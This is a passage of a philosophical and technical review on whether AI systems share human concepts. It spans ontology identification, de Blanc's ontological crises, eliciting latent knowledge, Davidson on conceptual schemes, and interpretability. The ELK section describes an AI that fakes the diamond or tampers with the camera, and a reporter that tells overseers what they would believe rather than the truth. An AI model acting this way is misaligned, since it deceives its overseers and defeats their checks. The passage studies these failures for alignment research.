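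Wentworth considers a deliberately extreme case in which human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's ontology. Nobody could then give the AI human values, or even an instruction it would reliably follow as intended. If it had the goal of keeping humans around, it would preserve whatever fit its own concept of "human", and it might replace us with something that also fit but used fewer resources. Researchers who looked inside it would find only rough clues to what it was doing. Wentworth thinks a more realistic fear is that a translation exists but is very long in the AI's internal language, so developers would need great precision to instil it. He gives Yudkowsky's side of this disagreement a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent.

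Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about training methods. He doubts that present methods can aim an AI at any target its builders choose, even if a reasonably short translation of that target exists. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect those methods to do this either.

Another participant, Ozzie Gooen, asked how an AI could be highly capable yet lack human concepts, given that language models can already discuss people. Wentworth answered by imagining an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields, the basic entities of modern particle physics. Its model contains people, in the sense that it simulates the fields that make them up, but its reasoning never uses the concept of a person. Anyone instructing it in its own terms would have to specify the instruction at the level of quantum fields.

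Such an AI could still hold a conversation by predicting what would follow each sound its loudspeaker could make, then producing the sounds that led to the outcome it sought. It could pass an exam similarly, by predicting what the examiner's hand would write beside each possible answer. Wentworth said he was playing devil's advocate and did not expect real systems to work like this, but the example is meant to show that skill in dealing with people does not strictly require human concepts.

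Gooen then asked why the missing concepts would matter if the AI behaved as though it had them. Wentworth answered that the AI's goal is also expressed in the AI's own concepts. Suppose people ask it to improve a company in a way they would accept after long deliberation. Its concepts of "company" and "accept" might match theirs in familiar situations but differ in new ones, as "grue" differs from "green" after midnight. Another commenter added that the danger is greatest when no real person is there to approve or object. A person's actual response is a physical event that can show the AI's prediction was wrong. Without that response, "what a person would accept" depends entirely on the AI's internal model of a person.

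David Jilk objected that a truly foreign mind would be much weaker than this story assumes. If it couldn't understand our concepts, it couldn't understand our books or equations either, and would have to rebuild science by experiment, which might take decades or centuries. If it understood us well enough to use our science, it could extend that understanding to our values. The objection works well against the idea of a completely foreign mind. The quantum-field AI avoids it only because Wentworth's example gives it a finished physics and unlimited computing power. But an AI could read our physics and still misunderstand our values if, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2024, concepts of value depend more on having a human mind than concepts of physics do.

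### The program that maximises diamond

An AI might also start with our concepts and outgrow them. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition, unlike vague words such as "fair". The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

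*Ontology identification problem* is an article on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky published much of his work on alignment. It describes hypothetical programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei. Their program represents a carbon atom as a basic object of type 6, with a list of the atoms bonded to it. To measure diamond, the program counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. This works as long as the program models the world as a collection of atoms.

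Then experiments reveal that atoms have parts. The new physics has no objects of type 6, so the old count no longer applies to anything. A person would decide that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons in their nuclei, and would go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and treats finding a general rule for it as an open problem.

Without such a rule, the program could stop trying to make diamonds in our world. Suppose it can consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms. The simplest such world that fits the new experiments contains an enormous computer that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the program's camera. The program would therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world around that computer. It would still predict its camera images correctly, so testing those predictions wouldn't reveal the problem.

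A program that can adopt the new physics still has to determine what counts as carbon. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two more neutrons. The original goal doesn't specify whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because the programmers had never heard of neutrons. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. We may know everything relevant about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still have to decide how much to care about it. Translating a goal into a new ontology can therefore also require a judgement about values.

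The program could ask its programmers what they meant, but it also needs a concept of "programmer". If that concept specifies something made of indivisible carbon atoms, the program will be unable to find any programmers after the same discovery.

Arbital expects the problem to appear long before an AI discovers new physics. A realistic system would describe the world at several levels, using wings to reason about flight and atoms to reason about chemistry. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds without learning anything new about matter, and a goal tied to the old representation would then no longer match how the system represents diamonds. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) also argues that there is no reason to assume an agent has exactly one ontology, since people don't. Developers who found "diamond" at one level of such a system would still need to know which level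 guided its actions.

### Carrying a goal from one model to another

Peter de Blanc proposed a formula for very simple worlds in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), four years before the diamond problem. He wrote that an agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it replaces its model of the world and its goal is no longer well defined in the new one. His models have a finite number of hidden states. The agent's action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state determines the probabilities of what the agent observes.

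The goal is a utility function, U₀, which gives every state of the old model a number. To find the value of a new state n, the agent asks how far n counts as each old state o. De Blanc writes the answer as a set of probabilities, φ(o | n), and averages the old utilities accordingly:

U₁(n) = Σₒ φ(o | n) × U₀(o)

If a new state counts half as an old state worth 1 and half as an old state worth 0, its utility is 0.5.

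The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model replace the other. The agent translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back. The result should be as close as possible to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models should also agree about observations. De Blanc quantifies each mismatch using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, and chooses the maps with the lowest total.

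De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best result from ten runs of a search program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and divided the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle positions. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other position got 0, as most people would expect.

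A smaller example shows what the method can miss. Suppose an agent guards a diamond, and its old model has just two states, "present" with utility 1 and "absent" with utility 0. Its camera shows a stone in the first state and an empty stand in the second. To keep things simple, the agent can only watch, and nothing in the room changes. It then adopts a new model with three states, one of which is a glass copy that looks the same on camera. De Blanc's criterion gives this translation:

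| New state | Counts as "present" | Counts as "absent" | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diamond | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Glass copy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty stand | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The glass copy counts as "present" because the camera shows a stone. The agent is now indifferent between the diamond and the glass. Its designers would hate this, but its old model contained no information about which one they wanted.

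In some cases, de Blanc's method can't distinguish between opposite goals. For example, an agent might be able to turn over a coin in a closed box but never see it. The old model has the states "heads", worth 1, and "tails", worth 0. The new model has states P and Q, and turning the coin over switches between them. The method uses only the structure of the models and, by design, ignores the states' labels. The agent could therefore match heads with either P or Q, and both translations would be perfect, although one reverses the goal.

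De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. He leaves open how to handle continuous models or changes to the agent's sensors, and he suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. An agent whose goal referred only to its sensor readings would never need to reinterpret that goal. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because designers care about the outside world, and the agent might manipulate the readings.

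### Getting an AI to report what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes an imagined AI that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. The AI then chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it couldn't forecast the images correctly. The problem is how to get at that knowledge.

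The obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, an added component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply correct answers only when they can tell what happened, so developers would train the reporter on those cases and hope that it also answered honestly in harder ones. The trouble is that two quite different reporters would pass the training:

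* The *direct translator* converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor stores what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and reports that it is in the vault, or in a robber's bag.
* The *human simulator* looks at the forecast video and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

In every training case, what the person would believe is true, so the two reporters give the same answers and score the same. But if a thief leaves a convincing picture in front of the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. If the people who supplied the training answers made some mistakes, training would favour the simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

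Christiano and colleagues try many remedies and look for a case in which each would fail. The person who operates the vault could supply the answers, since an operator knows about tricks that an onlooker would miss. But a simulator could imitate an onlooker who checks for every trick known to people, and still miss one that depends on undiscovered physics. Developers could also reward simplicity, because a translator needs only the definitions of a few human concepts, whereas a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the further the predictor's concepts are from ours, the longer the translation becomes, and beyond some point imitating a person is simpler than translating. Wentworth's fear of a very long translation leads to the same difficulty.

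The Alignment Research Center later invited outside proposals. One that received an honourable mention in its *ELK prize results* would reward reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening. The proposal compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to show the same images. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both. The test can therefore rule out a pure simulator, but a reporter could give different answers in the two worlds without giving true ones.

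*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned part of the argument into a theorem. Its example is an AI trained to judge whether computer code is correct, using an engineer's verdicts that are all accurate. The AI may learn to recognise correct code, or it may learn to predict the engineer's verdict, and the two give different answers when code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem covers any training method that looks only at behaviour and has no preference among systems that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, such a method cannot guarantee an honest system. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every optimal system will imitate the evaluator.

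The first result rules out a guarantee but does not establish how often training would go wrong. It also does not rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings. In their proof, Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so an AI could mislead us in this way even if its concepts were exactly like ours. Foreign concepts would add another problem, because it is unclear what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the AI's model.

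Christiano and colleagues do not claim that such a mismatch is likely. They reject any solution that fails in some conceivable case, so their examples only show what could happen. They doubt that an AI's concepts will differ from ours as neatly as quantum physics differs from our everyday picture of objects. They worry more about messy differences, where a person might not recognise the AI's concepts as abstractions at all, though they grant that language models may turn out to think mostly in human concepts.

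### Human text and superhuman ability

The main reply to all these arguments is that today's AI systems are trained on human writing. The diamond program and the quantum-field AI learn about the world from physics, and nothing in their design requires them to group things as people do. A language model has to predict what people write about theft, diamonds and fairness, and using human concepts is an efficient way to do that. Models' success at naming objects and rating nouns suggests that they learn many of these concepts. Christiano and colleagues themselves say a model understands a question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words in it mean.

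This reply makes it hard to believe that advanced systems descended from language models will lack human concepts altogether, but how they will use those concepts is less clear. A model could use human concepts to predict and talk to people, and different ones to work out what to do. Christiano and colleagues warned that as models improve, it may become harder to tell whether they are saying what they believe or only predicting what a person would say. Yudkowsky raised a similar concern when he remarked that words trace only the surface of thought.

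A model can learn people's existing concepts from human text, but it may need concepts that nobody has written about to do what no person can. Christiano and colleagues imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks to predict it, though people understand little about those networks except that they predict well. They think it possible that models will become less comprehensible as they pass human ability. They offer no measurements for this, and it is equally possible that a better model of the world would be tidier.

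New concepts need not replace old ones. A physicist who learns about quantum fields still knows what a chair is. An AI with many concepts of its own might understand "keep the diamond in the room", and the difficulty would then be checking its plans. In one of the center's examples, the vault's AI corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. The AI may share its overseers' concept of tampering, but the overseers have no way to recognise that this is tampering.

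Yudkowsky's most prominent recent statement, the September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about motives more than concepts. He and his coauthor Nate Soares, MIRI's president, predict that AIs will have "weird, strange, alien preferences" and will pursue them until humanity is extinct. Their main analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproduction and produced people who use contraception. The analogy supports a gap between what training rewards and what a system ends up wanting, but it gives much less support to a gap in concepts, since people who use contraception understand reproduction well.

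The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to the book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He takes the concern about inhuman drives seriously but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for AIs of intermediate ability that could help with safety research. If such AIs still think largely in terms learned from people, they could also help researchers study more capable successors before those successors' concepts become too foreign to understand.

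## The view that an untranslatable conceptual scheme makes no sense

If an AI's concepts were too foreign for anyone to understand, nobody could translate its conceptual scheme into ours. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argued that the idea of such a scheme is unintelligible. He was writing about human cultures and scientific traditions, and arguing against conceptual relativism, the doctrine that what counts as real depends on the scheme a person uses. He thought the usual evidence for relativism counted against it. For example, the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that the Hopi language contains a metaphysics so alien that Hopi cannot be matched to English, but then used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean.

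### Too many translations, or none

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist translating a wholly unknown language without a dictionary or interpreter, a task he called *radical translation*. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so pointing can't show which of these the speaker means. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to decide which foreign word means "same", and a different decision could save a rival translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that several complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still disagree with one another, with no fact about which is right. He called this the *indeterminacy of translation*, and the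 theory of natural latents is partly meant to ease it.

*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) compares Quine's linguist with engineers trying to work out what an opaque AI system's categories refer to. *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) turns the comparison into an experiment. Its researchers invented two vocabularies with deliberately incompatible categories, gave each to a language model acting as a native speaker, and had a scripted learner translate between them. Because they designed both vocabularies, they can check every translation. They call it the "kangaroo effect" when two guesses about a word agree on every scene shown so far and differ only on scenes not yet shown, much as "green" and "grue" do. This problem is milder than Quine's, because showing the right scene would settle it, whereas Quine's rival translations agree on every possible scene.

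Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who studied how scientific theories replace one another, raised nearly the opposite worry. Kuhn held that words such as "force", "mass" and "element" change their meaning in a scientific revolution, and that no neutral vocabulary exists for comparing the old theory with the new one. Feyerabend's explanation was that a theory's principles help fix the meanings of its words, so scientists who reject the principles lose the old meanings too. Arbital's diamond program is in a similar position when its physics no longer contains the indivisible atoms that its word "carbon" stood for. Kuhn and Feyerabend called the old and new theories *incommensurable*, which Davidson took to mean that nobody can translate one into the other.

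Quine's linguist therefore has too many acceptable translations, while someone facing an incommensurable theory has none. When a person gives an AI instructions, the choice between two translations of its words makes no practical difference if both fit everything it would ever say or do. But if no translation exists, the person cannot give the instruction.

Davidson remarked that Kuhn described pre-revolutionary science brilliantly in modern language, and took this to suggest that scientists before and after a revolution might be "only words apart". Kuhn later replied that learning a language is different from translating it. A historian can learn to think in the old terms and teach them to others, even if many old sentences have no modern equivalent.

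### The argument against total failure

Davidson separates total failure of translation, in which no significant range of sentences has a translation, from partial failure, in which some sentences do and others don't. His argument against total failure begins with four steps:

1. Conceptual schemes go with languages. Two people have different schemes only if nobody can translate between their languages.
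2. Speaking a language requires many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that the bridge is unsafe, for example, must intend to come across as believing it.
3. An observer can't attribute such detailed beliefs and intentions to a speaker without interpreting the speaker's words.
4. An observer who can't interpret any of the words therefore has no good reason to regard the sounds as language, or to think that a conceptual scheme lies behind them.

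Davidson admits that this is incomplete until someone explains the link between interpreting words and attributing beliefs. He therefore asks whether anyone can define a language without mentioning translation. Defenders of conceptual schemes usually say that a scheme either *organises* or *fits* nature or experience.

Davidson observes that a person can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but it is unclear what organising the closet itself would mean. A language that organises nature or experience must likewise pick out things within it. If those things are events such as losing a button or stubbing a toe, the language is already very like ours.

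As for fitting, a theory that fitted all possible evidence, past, present and future, would simply be true. An alien scheme would then be a set of sentences that are largely true but untranslatable. Davidson replies that we don't understand what "true" means for a language independently of translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language L to yield a statement of this form for every sentence s:

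s is true in L if and only if p

Here p is a translation of s into the language of the theory. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true in German if and only if snow is white. For an untranslatable language, there would be nothing to put in place of p.

This is the least convincing step. Tarski's requirement tests whether a definition of truth for a particular language is correct, and it doesn't show that people lack a more general idea of truth. Someone can understand the claim that a stranger has just said something true without knowing what the stranger said.

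### Charity and partial failure

Davidson's case against partial failure of translation depends on how we begin to interpret a speaker. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a different position on each. The friend may have misjudged where the smaller mast is. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what others call a ketch.

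Interpreters of an unknown language have this problem with every sentence. They can observe which sentences a speaker accepts as true, but acceptance depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes, and they can't work out either without knowing the other. Davidson's solution, the *principle of charity*, is to assume from the start that the speaker is right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards, and to choose meanings accordingly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, roughly the assumption that the speaker's beliefs are logically consistent, and correspondence, the assumption that the speaker responds to the same features of the world as the interpreter.

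The principle of charity allows for mistakes that the interpreter can explain, such as misjudging a mast in poor light. But Davidson insists that an interpreter can't choose to do without it, because there is no other way to begin.

Given this background of agreement, any remaining discrepancy could be a difference in concepts or in beliefs, and Davidson says that no evidence can force us to choose between these explanations. He concludes that partial failure of translation doesn't give a clear meaning to talk of different schemes either. He also rejects the conclusion that everyone shares one scheme, because "the same scheme" has no clear meaning if "different schemes" has none.

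Davidson does accept local mismatches. One language may have a word whose extension no word or phrase in another language matches, and speakers can identify the gap because both languages describe the same objects. Similarly, the woman of eighty can tell that she and her navigation assistant differ over "safe" because they agree about which street is which and how long each is.

Whether they differ in concepts or beliefs also matters more in practice than Davidson's conclusion suggests. Suppose someone told the assistant about the lane's broken flagstones. If it changed its verdict, the problem would have been missing information. If it still called the lane safe, its developers would have reason to change how it scores safety. This test wouldn't prove whether the difference was in concepts or beliefs, but it would show the developers what to fix.

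### Could a scheme exist that nobody could recognise?

One objection is that Davidson infers what could exist from what people could recognise. There may be languages that no human will ever identify, just as there may be planets that no human will ever detect. His own conclusion, that "we could not be in a position to judge" that others have radically different concepts, is compatible with their having such concepts.

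Davidson could reply that the comparison with planets begs the question. People understand how an undetected planet could exist because they know what a planet is, but he claims that they have no similar understanding of what a language is apart from the practice of interpreting one. This reply will persuade only those who already accept that a claim's meaning depends on how someone could tell that it was true.

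The decipherment of Linear B, a script used in Bronze Age Greece and Crete, gives some support to both sides. Scholars recognised it as writing for half a century before Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952, so they did not need a translation to know that it recorded a language. But they had already started interpreting it, since they could read its numerals and recognise some of its pictures of goods, and the language turned out to be an early form of Greek.

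Davidson also considers whether we could recognise an untranslatable language by relying on speakers of another language. Suppose English speakers can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Plutonian would then seem to be such a language. Davidson answers that we would have to know that the Saturnians really were translating. If they told us so, we might wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian correctly.

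Researchers who used today's AI systems to understand more advanced successors could find themselves in the same position. They could reasonably ask whether the older system was translating or making something up. But they could compare its reports with the successor's behaviour wherever they had another way to check. As with the reporter for the diamond vault, accurate reports in those cases wouldn't guarantee accurate reports elsewhere. The researchers would therefore have a reason to doubt the evidence, but not to call the idea of an untranslatable successor meaningless.

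### A mind with our concepts and many more

The hardest case for Davidson is a mind that has all our concepts and many others. We could translate only part of what it says, although it could translate everything we say. Davidson mentions such asymmetries in a parenthesis and sets them aside.

In the 1980s, the philosopher Thomas Nagel challenged Davidson's argument by imagining people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could talk to ordinary adults about food, weather and games, but they could never understand Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. If one of them used Davidson's argument to conclude that no concepts lay beyond their reach, they would be wrong. Nagel asked why adults should think their own position is any different.

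Davidson could answer that the nine-year-olds share a large body of beliefs with adults, so translation fails only partially. He would be right, but this limits what his argument can show, because the principle of charity requires enough agreement to start interpreting and does not limit how much may lie beyond that agreement.

Davidson could also say that people can learn new concepts and add words for them to their language, as physicists did when relativity changed the idea of simultaneity. This reply works where people can learn the concepts, but Nagel's example assumes that they can't. Finally, Davidson could ask what shows that the stronger mind's extra activity involves concepts at all. The results of that activity might show that it does. For example, the nine-year-olds could see that the adults' radios worked, and Go players could see that AlphaGo's move 37 helped it win.

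If Davidson is right, anything we can recognise as a speaker must share some concepts with us. Some of its concepts may still differ from ours, and the untranslatable part of its thinking may be larger than the shared part. An AI could therefore discuss streets, diamonds and the weather in terms we understand while planning with concepts we don't.

The argument also applies only to speakers, because Davidson ties schemes to languages. It does not cover a system that predicts the weather, which may group cases in ways that have no counterpart in any human language. It does not require similar internal organisation either. An interpreter who went only by behaviour would attribute ordinary human concepts to Wentworth's quantum-field AI.

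### What gives an AI's words their meaning

An AI's use of English words doesn't settle what those words mean. Davidson makes a similar point about people. He imagines a minister who orders citizens to talk about bodily states instead of feelings. The citizens might obey, but use the new phrases exactly as they had used the old ones.

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024, first published in 2021), Cappelen and Dever discuss SmartCredit, a program that assesses applicants for credit. They ask what makes its report that an applicant called Lucie is "high risk" a statement about the risk of lending to her, rather than about some pattern in the program's data. They answer with *externalism*, the view that the meaning of a word depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as the history of its use. The people who prepared SmartCredit's training examples labelled some of them "high risk",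 and those labels link the program's output to the property that people were talking about.

This approach weakens the role of charity. Suppose that Lucy, a student, has only ever heard one thing about Peano, which is an unreliable website's claim that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it. Lucy's belief would be true if "Peano" meant Gödel when she used it, but most people would say she has a false belief about Peano. Cappelen and Dever therefore prefer interpretations that maximise knowledge to those that maximise agreement. For an AI, they suggest looking at the knowledge its words give to the people who use them, since the system may not know anything. Davidson could treat Lucy's belief as an explicable error, because charity applies to her beliefs as a whole, but he would have more difficulty with a program that has no beliefs.

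Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen offer a simpler externalist account of language models. They argue that the words in a model's training text have histories connecting them to things in the world, and that a model can inherit their reference from the community that uses them. Ostertag (2025) calls this a more direct route to the conclusion that models can refer, because it doesn't rely on intentions or beliefs.

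In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) agree that someone can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, but argue that the person must intend to use the name as others do. They use an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which someone hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark. The new use has a history connecting it to the emperor, yet it refers to the aardvark. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that only a speaker's intention can settle whether "a bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They conclude that because language models lack such intentions, the models mean nothing by their words, although people can still learn truths from what they produce.

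The aardvark is a good counterexample to the claim that a word's history is always enough. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument that models lack the necessary intentions is less secure. They point out that a model encodes the letters of "bat" in the same way whether the word means the animal or the cricket bat. This is true of the encoding that enters the network, but the network then combines it with information from the surrounding words, so its later internal states can differ between the two meanings. They also object that nothing in a model's numbers shows that they stand for language rather than, say, proteins. But nothing in the firing of a single neuron shows what it stands for either, so the objection applies to brains too unless they can say what brains have that models lack.

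*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* offers a compromise between these positions. It denies that chains of human communication extend to a language model's use of names, but allows that the model's sentences can be true or false because of what its designers intended them to do. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, recommends judging models by theories of what gives words meaning, without first settling whether the models have meaningful mental states.

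Davidson's argument appears in a dispute about whether language models describe our world. Fazi argues in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* that a model constructs "a representational world within" and does not refer to the world outside. Denson objects in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* that it makes no more sense to say that a machine has its own separate world than to say that a human culture does. Denson argues that if a model's words mean anything, they are about the world we all live in. This is a fair use of Davidson, but it leaves open whether the words mean anything, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that they do.

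### Interpreting an AI from the inside

Davidson's interpreter works only from behaviour. David Lewis, replying to him in 1974, imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man, Karl, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody knows that much about a person, but Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that researchers come much closer with an AI, because they can inspect its calculations and see what it would do under different conditions.

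Chalmers wants them to use this access to find out not only which concepts are active in a system, but also what it treats as true and what it aims at. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Chalmers proposes working towards a *thought log*, a running record of a system's goals and judgements.

An internal state's *information*, meaning what it correlates with, and its *use*, meaning what it causes the system to do, can both help show what the state represents. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and found internal patterns that tracked which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed a pattern to represent a white piece instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. The correlation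 alone would have been weaker evidence, since a network can carry information it never uses.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why correlation is not enough to determine what a state represents. Suppose a state usually occurs when a system sees a dog, but sometimes also when it sees a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs, in which case the system sometimes makes mistakes, or it might represent dogs and badly lit horses, in which case it never does. They suggest looking at the state's role in the rest of the system, including how it contributes to success and failure. This would help to distinguish an error from an unfamiliar concept, which is the problem Davidson's interpreter faces with the yawl.

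Chalmers allows that an AI may have thoughts that no sentence of our language can express, and that people may need new notation to record them even imperfectly. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) develops this possibility into a direct challenge to Davidson. An AI asked why people in a town are dying younger might search medical, weather and traffic records and identify a single cause whose instances include some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. No human word covers all three. An interpreter might see that the system was classifying things but find no human category that matched. Interpretation might not even begin, since it relies on beliefs and desires that the system may not have.

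Davidson could accept the example of the town as a local mismatch, since the AI and its users agree about the patients, the birds and the weather. A harder example is an AI that draws maps and keeps revising its conventions until the maps have no recognisable symbols, distances or sentences. Davidson would ask why anyone should still call them maps. Cappelen and Dever take this question seriously. They want anyone who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because of where its quartz crystals are, to explain why the crystals have anything to do with meaning. For an AI, they would look for an explanation in the role its outputs play, such as guiding decisions. So they also think that an interpreter needs common ground with the system, but they don't require it to consist of shared beliefs or concepts.

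Cappelen and Dever also suggest what to do when translation fails. People could look for a concept of their own that is close enough, or they could try to acquire the AI's concept. Acquiring it takes more than defining a new word. If "gloobish" were defined as whatever feature makes the system's red light flash, someone who knew only that definition would have to watch the light to find out what was gloobish. To have the concept, people would need to learn to use the word as the AI does, which Cappelen and Dever think might require spending time interacting with the system.

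## The view that shared concepts have to be built

Like Cappelen and Dever, two groups of researchers think that people and AI systems will come to share some concepts only through deliberate effort, whereas Wentworth expects the world itself to lead them to the same concepts. Rane and colleagues want AI systems to learn human concepts before anyone tries to give them human values. Hewitt and colleagues want people and machines to share new words, so that each can learn concepts from the other.

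### Concepts before values

People disagree about values, sometimes violently, but they have elections, courts and other ways of handling the disagreement. Rane and colleagues argue that people also have the easily overlooked advantage of conceiving of the world in much the same way. Nobody can assume this about an AI system, so the researchers put concept alignment before value alignment.

One of their examples comes from child psychology. An adult pours equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one while a young child watches. The child still believes the tall glass holds more. If the two tried to share the juice, they could disagree even though both wanted equal shares. Correcting the child's values would not help, because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume.

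Another example, taken from Kuhn, is the word "motion" in physics. Followers of Aristotle and of Newton both used it, but Aristotelian physics tried to explain changes of quality, while Newtonian physics tried to explain the paths of projectiles. An Aristotelian and a Newtonian might disagree about which questions were worth asking.

The examples from machine learning are less subtle. One image classifier learned to identify wolves by the snow in the background of their photographs. A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian because, according to Rane and colleagues, the system had no concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk. Both systems predate today's large language models, which can explain what jaywalking is, but these examples show how a system can use the right label throughout its training and still have the wrong concept.

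Rane and colleagues also use Quine's "gavagai" to show that fluent English doesn't prove that an AI means what we mean, and they conclude that the real test is a shared conceptual structure. Quine would not have accepted this conclusion, because he held that translation is indeterminate. His argument also applies to any two people, yet people usually manage to talk to each other. The examples of the juice and the wolves support the case better.

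*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) also defends putting concepts before values, as "a matter of operational order", but allows that present training methods work where people and the system already represent a situation in compatible ways. That version is easier to accept than a rule that all concepts must match before any work on values begins, because teaching a system which cases count as "fair" or as "harm" teaches it about concepts and values at once. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and defined value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents, which leaves room to correct concepts along the way. Putting concepts first is most useful for diagnosing problems. For example, the developers of the navigation assistant should find out what it counts as safe before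 they conclude that it gives too little weight to safety.

### Senses, standards and conversation

Rane and colleagues propose several ways to bring human and AI concepts closer together, including connecting words with the senses. The psychologist Susan Carey holds that children first learn some words as placeholders and gradually fill them with meaning. Rane and colleagues see a parallel in AI systems that start from a language model and then learn from pictures or a robot's sensors. Their main example is PaLM-E, a 2023 robotics model that performed very well on robot tasks and became better at connecting language with images.

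Rane and colleagues would also use psychology to set standards. Researchers could establish at what age children recognise an apple, when they know what it is like to hold and bite one, and how many adults picture a red apple rather than a green one. Developers could then test whether a system knows what one person can reasonably assume another knows. Rane and colleagues want stronger proof from a machine than from a person, because a machine lacks a human body and human experience.

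The remaining way to build shared concepts is interaction. People in conversation pick up each other's words and sentence structures, and they can switch from picturing red apples to green ones as soon as someone mentions the colour. AI developers already use a limited form of interaction called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a system's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Rane and colleagues object that this method changes behaviour, and that nobody knows how those changes affect the system's concepts. Their objection applies to the AI that learns to predict an engineer's verdict on computer code instead of recognising correct code.

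### How speakers establish common ground

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe how people make sure they have understood each other. Two people's *common ground* is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share and take each other to share. *Grounding* is the process of making what one of them has just said part of that common ground.

Clark and Brennan divide this process into a presentation phase, in which a speaker offers some words, and an acceptance phase, in which the listener gives evidence of having understood them. People look for positive evidence, such as a nod, continued attention or a reply that fits, rather than simply assuming that silence means understanding. Sometimes acceptance comes only after a repair. In one recorded conversation, a man asked a woman whether she and her husband had a car. She replied "have a car?", and he said yes before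 she answered that they didn't.

Speakers who doubt their own wording can offer it as a question. Someone trying to identify an abstract figure for a partner called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", and the rising tone invited the partner to suggest something better. This can take less work than planning a perfect description, and Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise the total work the two sides do. They stop clarifying when both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their purpose. A rough idea is enough for gossip, but callers to British directory enquiries, who needed the exact telephone number, repeated it back more than 70 per cent of the time.

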